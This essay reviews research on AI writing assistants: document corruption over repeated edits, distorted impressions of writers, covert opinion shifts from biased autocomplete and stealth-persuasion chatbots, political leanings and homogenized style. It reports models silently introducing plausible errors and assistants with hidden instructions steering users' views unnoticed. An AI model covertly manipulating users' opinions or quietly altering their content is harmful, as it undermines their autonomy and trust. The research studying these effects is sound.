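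Changing a text's tone can also change its content. In one example, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The edit removed the insult, but also the claim about who would be responsible.

It can be hard for people to judge whether a rewrite has changed a text's meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators checked scientific claims that models had been told to rewrite without changing the meaning. The annotators agreed that the meaning rarely changed but disagreed about which claims had changed.

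Most of the shift in the embeddings probably reflects changes in style and emphasis, and asking an AI to fix the grammar shifts a text's embedding far less than asking it to rewrite the text. AI editing does change the conclusions of some texts, but nobody has yet reliably counted how often this happens.

### Errors over long chains of edits

A model can also damage a document in ways unrelated to framing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a test covering 52 kinds of professional document, from accounting ledgers to recipes and sheet music. The model makes an edit and then undoes it. For example, it might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back together in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers can measure the damage without writing a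 correct answer for every task.

Laban and colleagues chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits. By the end, the three strongest of the 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of about 25% of the content, compared with about 50% across all the models. Each edit took place in a fresh session, with irrelevant files alongside the document and nobody checking the work between edits, and they caution that the absolute scores depend on this set-up. The models tested also date from March 2026 or earlier. OpenAI's models had improved from a score of 14.7% to 71.5% in the preceding 16 months, so the 25% figure will probably soon be out of date.

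The damage was much smaller after the first round trip, when the three strongest models still preserved about 95% of the content. It built up unevenly. Many round trips were almost perfect, but a few lost ten points or more, and these accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Weaker models mostly left things out, while the strongest ones more often kept an item but got it wrong, which is harder to notice when skimming a finished document.

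Laban and colleagues needed a separate scoring method for each type of document because general similarity measures missed too much. For example, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 barely alters the text of a recipe but ruins the dish. Their recipe score penalises that change heavily but does not penalise a change from 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms. The general measures they tried, including an AI judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores. This is another reason why a high similarity score does not prove that a document is intact.

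Factual errors like these are not evidence of a shift in values. If an assistant changed the library's annual saving from £200,000 to £20,000, anyone could find the mistake by checking the budget, and a more accurate model would make it less often. But a more accurate model might be just as likely to write that the closure "still leaves residents a library four miles away", because that sentence favours the council without containing a factual error. Random errors also tend to cancel out across many letters, whereas a preference for the council's side would add up.

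The reversed premise about perks and cons could be a slip or part of a tendency to favour the technology, and a single essay can't show which. A researcher could find out by collecting many edits that changed a writer's position and counting how many went in each direction. If there were 20 such edits and the direction were random, 15 or more would favour self-driving cars only about 2% of the time. The sample would need roughly equal numbers of drafts on each side, because random reversals in a mostly sceptical set would mostly favour the cars.

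## How readers judge people who write with AI

An assistant can change how readers see a writer without touching the argument. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, measured how large the changes are. (The paper has also circulated as *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*.)

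### The main experiment

The team ran its main study in June and July 2025.

1. Each of 1,501 writers, a sample chosen to reflect the UK census on age, gender and race, received three political propositions at random from a pool of 100. One was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. Equal numbers of propositions suited left-wing and right-wing views.
2. For each proposition, the writer rated their agreement, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
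3. A model received one of these and wrote its own paragraph. The three models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT. Every writer encountered all three models and all three kinds of input.
4. After making any edits, the writer chose which of the two paragraphs they would use to explain their opinion to someone.
5. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated ten paragraphs each on 29 attributes, and the team did not mention AI.

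The main analysis uses the edited AI paragraphs. It leaves out cases where writers preferred their own version, since they presumably wouldn't have sent the AI one. Including those cases makes no real difference to the results.

### What changed in readers' eyes

The team reports most of its results as average marginal effects. It fitted a statistical model to the ratings, used the model to predict how readers would rate each paragraph with and without AI assistance, and averaged the differences. By this measure, assistance made writers seem 7.4 points more confident on a scale from 0 to 100. That is about a third of the standard deviation in ratings of unassisted writers' confidence (24.1), and many people writing alone still seemed more confident than many who used an assistant.

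| How the text or writer seemed | Average change (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Informative | +22.7 |
| Optimistic | +9.5 |
| Clear | +9.0 |
| Relevant | +8.3 |
| Confident | +7.4 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.2 |
| Disgusted | −3.1 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.7 |
| Afraid | −0.6 |

Writers also seemed 4 to 5 points more extreme in their political opinions. All 29 attributes changed by a statistically significant amount, but with 2.9 million ratings, even a change too small to notice can be significant, such as the 0.6-point drop in fear.

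The team reports odds ratios for attributes that readers rated in ordered categories, such as education and income. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds ratio for education was 5.3. If a reader would place half of the unassisted writers above some level of education, the odds are 1 to 1. Assistance raises them to 5.3 to 1, so the reader would place about 84% of the assisted writers above that level. This is a very large effect, though it doesn't mean writers were 5.3 times as likely to seem educated. The odds ratio was 4.4 for higher income and 4.1 for seeming to be a native English speaker. For seeming White it was only 1.1, which would raise a share of 80% to about 81%.

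To test whether these new impressions were wrong, Röttger and colleagues compared readers' ratings with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that assistance made readers less accurate. For confidence, this is strong evidence of distortion, because writers know better than anyone how sure they feel. The evidence is weaker for knowledge, which people often misjudge in themselves. Even so, if the AI paragraphs had only expressed people more clearly, readers' ratings should have moved closer to the writers' own.

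Readers also saw the assisted writers as more alike. Their ratings varied significantly less on 22 of the 29 attributes. For perceived confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5, a 28% drop in variance.

The three models had similar effects on readers' ratings. Across the 20 attributes readers rated from 0 to 100, the average effect, ignoring direction, was 8.4 points for Claude and ChatGPT and 8.3 for DeepSeek. No two models moved the same attribute significantly in opposite directions. The pattern therefore probably comes from something current assistants share, which Röttger and colleagues suspect is training on human preferences.

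### How much the writer supplies

Distortion depended heavily on what the model received.

| What the model received | Average distortion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Agreement rating only | 10.2 |
| Bullet points | 9.8 |
| Full paragraph, with a request to "improve" it | 5.9 |
| Full paragraph, with a request to "rewrite" it | 4.5 |

Bullet points barely helped, even though they gave the writer's reasons for the opinion. The large drop came only when the model had the writer's own sentences to work from. This suggests that readers judge a person more by the wording than by the reasons, and a model working from bullet points has to supply nearly all of the wording. Someone who wants to sound like themselves would do better to give the model a rough paragraph than a careful list of points.

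It is less clear why "improve" distorted more than "rewrite", which sounds more drastic. Perhaps the model adds the clarity and confidence that raters like when told to "improve" a text, but only changes the wording when told to "rewrite" it.

### Whether preference amounts to consent

Writers edited the AI paragraph in 23% of cases, usually only slightly. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical text, the median edited paragraph scored 0.96. Writers preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest.

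The same people objected to many of the ways the assistant had changed how they came across. The team asked them how far they agreed that it would be okay for AI to change their writing in various ways, where 0 meant strong disagreement and 50 meant ambivalence. On average, people welcomed seeming clearer (80.8), more informative (72.5) and more relevant (71.7). They did not want to seem more extreme (35.0) or less open to changing their views, and they generally disliked changes to their apparent emotions and background. Many also objected to seeming more moderate than they were, but about one and a half times as many objected to seeming more extreme.

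Choosing the AI paragraph arguably amounts to consent, since the writers had read it and could change any word. Warnings about the distortions didn't reliably change writers' choices, so Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain those choices.

That conclusion may be too strong. Writers who are warned that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme can't tell from the warning whether a particular paragraph does so. They may believe the warning, dislike the tendency, and still judge the text in front of them to be fine. The writers Bhat and colleagues studied likewise felt in control while missing the influence of inline suggestions.

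Writers also had to accept or reject all the changes together. Readers who found a writer more extreme also tended to find that writer more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52), so someone who picks the clearer paragraph will often get the more extreme one. When the team later selected AI drafts that stayed closer to the writer's stance, writers chose them less often, which fits this explanation.

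So the choice is good evidence that writers accept the words, but weak evidence that they accept the impression they give readers, because the writers never saw the readers' ratings. A better test would show writers how strangers had rated both paragraphs and then let them choose. Even then, only the writer would have consented. Readers, who haven't been asked, also have an interest in knowing how sure the writer is.

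### Whether readers act on the impression

In June 2026, the team ran two further experiments to test whether these impressions affect what readers do. Both drew on the main study, using the 200 pairs of paragraphs in which assistance had changed readers' ratings the most and the 200 in which it had changed them the least. In every pair, the model had worked from bullet points.

In the first experiment, 802 readers played a trust game. For each of four paragraphs, a reader received 20p and decided how much to give to the author. Readers believed the author would get three times that amount and could return any amount. A reader who expects a fair return should give more, so the size of the gift measures trust. (The researchers actually paid every reader one and a half times what they gave.) Readers gave assisted writers 1.56p more on average.

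The second experiment measured persuasion. Each of 7,996 readers rated their agreement with five propositions, from 0 to 100, before and after reading a paragraph paired with each one. Four of the paragraphs were about the propositions, and the fifth was a control on an unrelated subject such as coral reefs. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the writer's position than human ones did.

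| Advantage of AI-assisted over human paragraphs | Pairs with little distortion | Pairs with much distortion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (pence given, out of 20) | +0.58 | +2.49 | +1.56 |
| Persuasion (points, out of 100) | no significant difference | +2.87 | +1.41 |

Röttger and colleagues infer that the effects come specifically from assistance that distorts, rather than from assistance as such. The design doesn't quite establish this, because the team selected pairs by how much the ratings had changed rather than assigning distortion at random. Their measure of distortion includes clarity and informativeness, and informativeness changed the most. Many of the high-distortion pairs may contain a weak human paragraph that the model greatly improved. Readers might then have trusted the assisted writer because the argument was better, not because they had a false impression of the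 person.

Researchers could test whether readers' trust comes from clearer writing or from a false impression of the writer by using pairs of paragraphs that seem equally clear and informative but differ in how confident or well educated the writer seems. If readers still trusted the assisted writer more, the false impression would be the more likely cause. The distinction may not matter much to the person being persuaded, since the assistant gave one side of a political argument an advantage in either case.

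### Where the results may not apply

Röttger and colleagues list several limits. The paragraphs had no consequences for the people writing them, who might edit more carefully when a job or a friendship is at stake. In ordinary life, readers often know the writer or will deal with them again, which could weaken or strengthen the distortion. All the participants were in the UK and all the topics were political, so a cover letter or a condolence message might produce a different pattern. The models date from mid-2025. The trust and persuasion experiments were run a year later but reused the same paragraphs, so they add no evidence about newer models.

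The readers also did not know AI was involved, and knowing could reverse the benefit. University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people judge AI-assisted creative writing as less authentic and less enjoyable even when the content is identical. A writer who uses AI may therefore gain trust from unsuspecting readers but lose the trust of readers who suspect AI was involved.

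### More extreme or more neutral

These findings seem to contradict the money-and-happiness experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which heavy users of a chatbot wrote more neutral essays than people without one. The most likely explanation is that the models received different inputs. In the UK study, the model always received the writer's stance, even if only as a number. In the essay experiment, people started from an open question, and at least one heavy user typed that question directly into the chat.

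Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct comparison in *IssueBench*, which tested GPT-4o mini, the model in the essay experiment, among others. They collected 212 political issues and thousands of request templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. They put each issue into 1,000 templates in three versions: neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad"). Another model classified the stance of each text. The table counts the issues on which at least half of GPT-4o mini's texts took the same stance.

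| Version of the request | Mostly neutral texts | Mostly positive texts | Mostly negative texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stance | 69 issues | 67 issues | 44 issues |
| Positive stance | 6 issues | 167 issues | 1 issue |
| Negative stance | 0 issues | 0 issues | 197 issues |

Almost no texts were neutral when the request stated a stance. A resident who asks for "a letter about closing the Mill Road library" might get a balanced one, but will probably get a letter against the closure if they say they oppose it.

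However, GPT-4o mini was not always neutral when the stance was left open. For example, it was mostly neutral on the ethics of abortion but consistently favoured reducing carbon emissions. Whether money brings happiness isn't a political issue, so we can only infer that the model treated it like one of the 69 neutral issues.

*IssueBench* also doesn't explain why readers found assisted writers more extreme than the same people writing alone. It has no human texts for comparison, and GPT-4o mini often hedged even when arguing for a position. On 77 of the 167 positive issues, its typical text also mentioned some drawbacks. The model may write a standard opinion piece, with a firm position and a brief concession, whoever is asking. This would make a mildly opposed resident sound firmer and might make a furious one sound milder. Confident phrasing could also make writers seem more extreme, since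 readers associate confidence with extremity. Both explanations are guesses. To test the first, researchers would need to compare the distortion for writers who began with weak opinions and those who began with strong ones.

The two experiments also measured different things. In one, human readers judged how extreme a writer seemed; in the other, an AI judge sorted essays as for, against or neutral. The AI judge could label a sentence such as "The evidence clearly shows that money helps only up to a point" neutral even if it sounded confident to a reader.

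In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models draft or improve social media posts on contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. The models tended to shift posts from both sides in the same direction. For example, Google's Gemma 3 12B moved posts about feminism towards support, whichever side the writer was on. It also moved posts towards support on every other topic in that test except atheism, where it moved them towards opposition.

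The team scored the posts by comparing their embeddings with those of posts that people had labelled as for or against an issue. This method may mistake politeness for agreement. If the labelled posts against feminism were ruder, any polite rewrite would look more supportive. Adding conservative viewpoints to the model's instructions weakened or reversed its shift in favour of abortion, so the scores do respond to stance. But polite wording could still raise all the scores by a fixed amount.

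To study the wider consequences, Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the assistant's effect with a simple formula, which also helps to compare the three patterns. Let $x$ be the stance of the original text, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The stance after editing is

$$f(x) = m x + (1 - m)\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the stance that the assistant leaves unchanged. If $m$ is below 1, the assistant pulls every text towards $\nu$. The paper considers only this case, but a value above 1 would push texts away from $\nu$. The following example uses invented numbers for two writers who disagree equally strongly.

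| Effect of the assistant | Writer at 0.30 | Writer at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards neutrality ($m = 0.8$, $\nu = 0.5$) | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Pull towards one side ($m = 0.8$, $\nu = 0.9$) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Push towards both extremes ($m = 1.2$, $\nu = 0.5$) | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The writer at 0.70 ends up at 0.74 in both of the last two rows, so a study of that writer alone could not distinguish a partisan assistant from a polarising one. The two assistants differ in where they move the writer at 0.30.

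The example also suggests that a pull towards one side can't fully explain the UK result. In the middle row, one writer becomes more extreme and the other more moderate, and their average distance from the midpoint falls from 0.20 to 0.16. But Röttger and colleagues found that average extremity rose on propositions balanced between left and right. Unless most of their writers already agreed with the models, the assistants must also have strengthened the opinions they received. A model might do both, making everyone sound surer but strengthening the opinions it favours slightly more. An average across all writers would hide that difference.

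## Whether writing with AI changes the writer's own opinions

An assistant can change the stance of a text without changing the writer's own opinion. For example, a resident who opposes the closure of the Mill Road library might send the council a letter that an assistant has softened, and remain just as opposed.

### The social media experiment

Jakesch and colleagues gave the first large demonstration that writing with an AI assistant can change the writer's opinions. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to join a mock Reddit discussion and write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third, chosen at random, wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. Its suggestions appeared inline, and writers could accept them word by word.

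The team had 500 other people label the sentences to measure the effect on the text. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Writers with the positive assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios, which would mean that the share of positive sentences rose from 28% to about 44% and the share of negative ones from 38% to about 55%. Each assistant moved the average opinion in the text by about half a standard deviation.

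The effect on attitudes was less than half as large. After the essay, participants answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The team didn't ask this question straight after the essay, to make its purpose less obvious. In the control group, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who used the positive assistant. The positive assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

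Laziness explains part of the effect on the text. People who finished in under 160 seconds wrote essays that leaned further towards the assistant's side than those of people who took four to six minutes. But most participants did some of the writing themselves. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any words from the model, and only 11.5% came entirely from it. Laziness is also a poor explanation for the survey results, since changing their answers saved participants no effort.

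The team didn't ask for opinions before the essay, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair. Afterwards, the team asked participants what they had thought before the discussion, and even these recollections differed by assistant, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people may have remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was, and so not noticed a change.

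### More divisive topics

Social media is a fairly mild subject, and many people have no fixed view on it. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, went beyond that subject with two experiments on 2,582 people in total. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data.

In one experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some received suggestions from GPT-3.5, about 24 words at a time, that always favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than the control group's. An average shift of half a point could mean, for example, that half the participants moved one point and the rest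 did not move.

In the other experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some of them with suggestions from GPT-4. The suggestions had a liberal bias on some topics and a conservative bias on others. The team had surveyed the same people weeks earlier, so it could measure how far each person's opinion moved. Those who used the assistant moved towards its position, while the control group didn't move. This result is harder to dismiss than the earlier one because it doesn't depend on comparing different people or on anyone's memory.

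The standardized-testing experiment also included a group that read the model's arguments as a static list before writing without an assistant. The list changed people's opinions less than the assistant's suggestions did, so learning new arguments can't fully explain the assistant's effect, though it may explain part of it.

The comparison doesn't prove that the act of writing made the difference. Participants saw the list only once, before they started, whereas the suggestions appeared throughout, fitted the sentence in progress, and came just when the writer was looking for something to say. Interaction can also make AI more persuasive when nobody is writing an essay. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation moved people's political opinions more than a static message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Interaction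 may also explain some of the advantage of suggestions over a list.

About 30% of the participants who were offered suggestions on standardized testing accepted none of them, but their opinions still shifted. Scientific American reports that opinions also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text on the other topics. People who refuse every suggestion are not a random group, so comparing them with the control group needs some care. However, participants in the social media experiment accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant. If that holds here, those who refused everything probably started out further from the assistant's position than average, which makes their shift toward it more striking.

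Most people didn't notice the bias. According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In the social media experiment, 10% of the writers who agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Warning people about the bias didn't reduce the shift in their opinions.

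Writers could consider the suggestions carefully and still call them reasonable. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but kept accepting criticisms of it because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". The bias was in which true sentences the assistant offered, so writers couldn't detect it by checking each sentence separately.

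### How writing could change a mind

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't identify the mechanism, and suggested three possible explanations. People may adjust the opinion they report to fit what they have just written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). They may infer their opinion from what they wrote (self-perception). Or the task may bring one side's arguments to mind, making them the easiest to recall during the survey (biased scanning).

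Dissonance and self-perception both require the writer to have written something on the assistant's side. There is separate evidence that writing can change opinions without autocomplete. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025), some participants wrote from the perspective of people who disagreed with them. Immediately afterwards, about 68% of them showed an improved stance on the study's measure. At a later follow-up, the figure was 46%, compared with about 14% of those who had written from their own side. The groups were small, and these participants had agreed to argue the other side, whereas people using autocomplete have not.

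This explanation doesn't easily account for the people who accepted no suggestions. Some may have used the assistant's ideas in their own words, but some of the people whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed wrote rebuttals, which ought to push their opinions away from the assistant's. Biased scanning accounts for them better, since it requires only that people read the suggestions and think about them. But it doesn't easily explain why a static list of the same arguments had less effect. It would do so only if arguments were more persuasive when they appeared in the middle of a sentence, which is plausible but untested.

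Bhat and colleagues call it "reactive writing" when writers switch from searching for ideas to judging the assistant's. In the interviews, one participant who used to pause while writing learned to type fast enough that no suggestion could appear. Two others read the first few suggestions carefully, came to trust them, and then began accepting sentences before they had finished reading them.

Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 sessions from the original social media experiment, so this is a closer look at the same people, not a replication. Writers with an assistant took on average 31% of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of a typical session, while comparable pauses in the control group would have totalled about 72 seconds. The team attributes the difference to reading and judging suggestions.

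In the logs, topics that the assistant suggested more often also took up more of the finished essays. A language model sorted the text into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and keeping in touch with friends. How often the assistant suggested a topic explained 85% of the variation in the topic's share of the essays. Part of this is automatic, because the essays include accepted suggestions. For only the words that people typed themselves, the figure was 51%. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a writer would type something about it by 1.65. If 20% of writers would have raised a topic anyway, the share would rise to about 29%.

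These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because writers also influenced its suggestions. The model continued whatever they had already typed, so someone who began with loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and it shows that people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without one. But that comparison also counts the text that writers accepted from the assistant. Bhat and colleagues describe their work as "not strictly causal".

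Reactive writing therefore explains well how an assistant's priorities get into an essay, but less well how they change the writer's opinions, because the analysis didn't test whether the writers whose topics changed most also changed their opinions most. A study could separate the effects of reading and writing by pairing participants. One would write with the assistant, and the other would watch a replay of the session, with the same suggestions at the same moments, but write nothing. If both participants' opinions shifted equally, the cause would be exposure to the arguments, while a larger shift in the writer would point to self-persuasion.

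### Whether ordinary assistants lean

Researchers had told these assistants to take a side, and in the social media experiment 86% of the complete suggestions supported the intended view. The results so far can therefore be read as showing only that whoever controls an assistant could use it to influence people. For them to matter in ordinary use, models without such instructions would have to favour some views strongly enough to change someone's opinion.

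Models lean politically on many issues when they aren't told which stance to take, and the best evidence comes from writing tasks. In *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues compared the default stances of eight models from 2024 with the views of American voters on 20 issues, scoring each stance from −1 (all against) to 1 (all in favour). The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On half the issues, they were more extreme than either party's voters. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the largest model in each family scored about −0.5. The voters were visitors to a political quiz website, and 20 issues are too few to represent American politics.

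Newer models differ from one another more. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models in Swedish shortly before Sweden's September 2026 election. They applied the *IssueBench* method to 107 policy proposals and 77 kinds of writing task, such as speeches and letters, again using another model to judge stance. The table counts the proposals on which at least half of a model's texts fell into the same category when the request was supposedly neutral.

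| Model | Supportive | Neutral or balanced | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 54 |
| ChatGPT | 7 | 77 | 23 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 |

No model was mostly opposed to any proposal, probably because of how the requests were worded. One "neutral" request asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already takes a side. On a scale from −2 to 2, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, though few people would support both. The models seem largely to have argued for whatever the request proposed.

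The differences between models are more informative, since every model received the same requests. Grok scored −0.46 on a third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the act, so it leaned conservative both times. It also supported requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants much more strongly than the other models did. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. Human coders had not yet finished checking the classifications.

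Models can show different political leanings on questionnaires than in writing tasks. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) places models on the libertarian left by default, based on their answers to individual propositions, but models asked to answer as centrists gave much the same answers. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall, but often only because strongly liberal positions on some topics cancelled out strongly conservative ones on others. An overall score therefore does little to predict which way a model would lean in a letter about one policy.

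### Whether an uninstructed lean moves anyone

Jakesch and colleagues and Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave every assistant they tested a hidden instruction, so the nearest evidence on assistants without one comes from conversation rather than writing. In a preregistered experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy issue with a model. Models instructed to argue for one side shifted opinions by more than 10 percentage points compared with uninstructed models, which had no detectable effect. The results also ruled out the smallest effect that the team had decided in advance would matter, so the null result was not merely due to too few participants.

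This is the best evidence against the view that writing with AI changes the writer's opinions, but it doesn't settle the question. People in a conversation read the model's words as someone else's, whereas an autocomplete suggestion becomes part of a text they sign. If writers change their minds by persuading themselves, we shouldn't expect to see the effect in conversation. Still, anyone who thinks ordinary autocomplete shifts opinions now has to explain why the same slant would work there but not in conversation.

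A second null result comes from *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), which tested an AI that helps people think without writing for them. Some participants reflected on a policy with the AI before discussing it in a group. Over the whole experiment, their opinions changed by an average of 0.73 points, compared with 0.79 in the control group, and the direction of change didn't differ either. So using an AI while forming an opinion doesn't necessarily steer that opinion.

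A biased assistant can change users' opinions only if it has an opportunity to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

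The main reason seems to be that the subject rarely came up. Only 60% of people with the biased version ever had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and it took an economics news feature and suggested topics to get that many. Even if the whole effect came from those people, it was only about 0.06 standard deviations per person.

Someone drafting a letter about a library closure has already raised the subject, so a biased writing assistant has an immediate opportunity to influence them. But most writing isn't about contested subjects. Röttger and colleagues searched 1.77 million opening messages to chatbots and found about 8,700 requests for help with writing on political issues, or 0.5%. The true share is somewhat higher, because they kept only messages in English. The result still suggests that only a small minority of chatbot sessions involve political opinions, though the share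 may differ for inline suggestions in email.

The missing experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual level of significance, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group. For an effect of 0.2, as in the social media experiment, that is about 390. If an ordinary assistant had a quarter of that effect, it would take about 6,300. Measuring opinions beforehand reduces the number, but a null result from a few hundred writers would say very little.

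### How long a shift lasts

Both co-writing teams measured opinions only shortly after the essay, so there is no direct evidence on whether the shifts last. Related experiments suggest that the shifts would partly fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

Velez and colleagues also tested social media, the topic Jakesch and colleagues had used. In the weeks before their main experiment, they paid people to discuss it with the chatbot, which was instructed to be either positive or balanced. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, close to the effect of the biased writing assistant. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, or 60% of the original. If a shift of 0.2 from co-writing faded at similar rates, 0.07 to 0.12 would remain after three or four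 weeks.

With repeated use, a fading effect could still build up. Suppose that each session adds a shift $s$, and that a fraction $r$ of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. After many sessions the total approaches

$$s + sr + sr^2 + \dots = \frac{s}{1-r}$$

With $s = 0.2$, one session a month, and 40% of the shift surviving each month, the total levels off at about 0.33 standard deviations. With one session a week and the same rate of fading, it would reach almost 1. A shift that large is hard to believe. The calculation assumes that each session adds as much as the last, which is doubtful because an argument probably has less effect the fifth time. Few people write about the same controversy every week, either.

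Velez and colleagues did not see effects on opinion build up across their weekly surveys. But people whose chatbot argued for basic income averaged only 3.0 conversations that mentioned it over the eight weeks, and those whose chatbot argued against it averaged 1.8, so the study barely tested repetition. A better test would have people write about the same issue several times with the same assistant, then survey them a month after the last essay. Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed people weeks before they wrote, so surveying participants again weeks afterwards should be feasible.

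## Whether AI assistance makes writing more alike

Homogenization means that texts by different people become more alike, so nobody can detect it by reading only one of them. Suppose that four residents write to the council about the Mill Road library and an assistant polishes each letter. To see whether the letters had become more alike, a reader would have to compare them with one another, both before and after the polishing.

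| Writer | Quality out of 10, before and after | Words per sentence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 → 7 | 7 → 13 |
| B | 6 → 7 | 15 → 17 |
| C | 6 → 8 | 23 → 21 |
| D | 7 → 8 | 31 → 25 |

The assistant improves all four residents' letters, but it also moves each letter's sentence length halfway towards the mean of 19 words. The mean stays the same, while the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) falls from 80 to 20. Each resident sees only an improvement, but a councillor who reads all four letters may find it harder to tell the writers apart.

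Sentence length is one of many features that can converge. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) lists claims, themes, examples, narrative elements and phrasing. Researchers often study style by measuring variance, as in the example, and ideas by measuring how close the texts' embeddings are to each other. The results can differ because four residents could make the same argument in different sentences, or make different arguments in the same polished tone.

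### Style before and after ChatGPT

The largest study of style, by Zhivar Sourati, Morteza Dehghani and their co-authors, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It covers more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets. One part is observational, and the rest examines how people's texts change when models rewrite them. The models left most of the core content unchanged.

For the observational part, the team collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 local news articles and the abstracts of 80,238 computer science papers, starting in 2018. For each month, they calculated how much the texts varied in complexity, using measures such as richness of vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. The variation dropped when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In the stories and abstracts, the share of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict the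 variation in later ones. The news articles showed no such link, possibly because newsrooms already enforce a consistent style. In *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?* (Medzerian, 2026), Sourati stresses that plain and elaborate styles moved closer together without writing becoming simpler.

The timing suggests that ChatGPT was responsible but doesn't prove it. If newcomers began posting AI-written stories on the forum, the variation could fall without any existing writer changing style.

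The controlled part avoids this problem by comparing each text with a rewrite of itself. The team took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and rewrote them with the three older models it had used to test whether rewriting preserves content. They report that the variance in complexity fell by 21 to 50%, which is a fall of 11 to 29% in the standard deviation, so the texts kept most of their spread. With two simple instructions, one to rephrase and one to correct syntax and grammar, variance fell significantly in ten of twelve comparisons. But when Llama 3 corrected the abstracts, their variance rose by about 23%, although this increase was not significant in the main test. No writer could reject the changes, so the figures may overstate the effect when people check the result.

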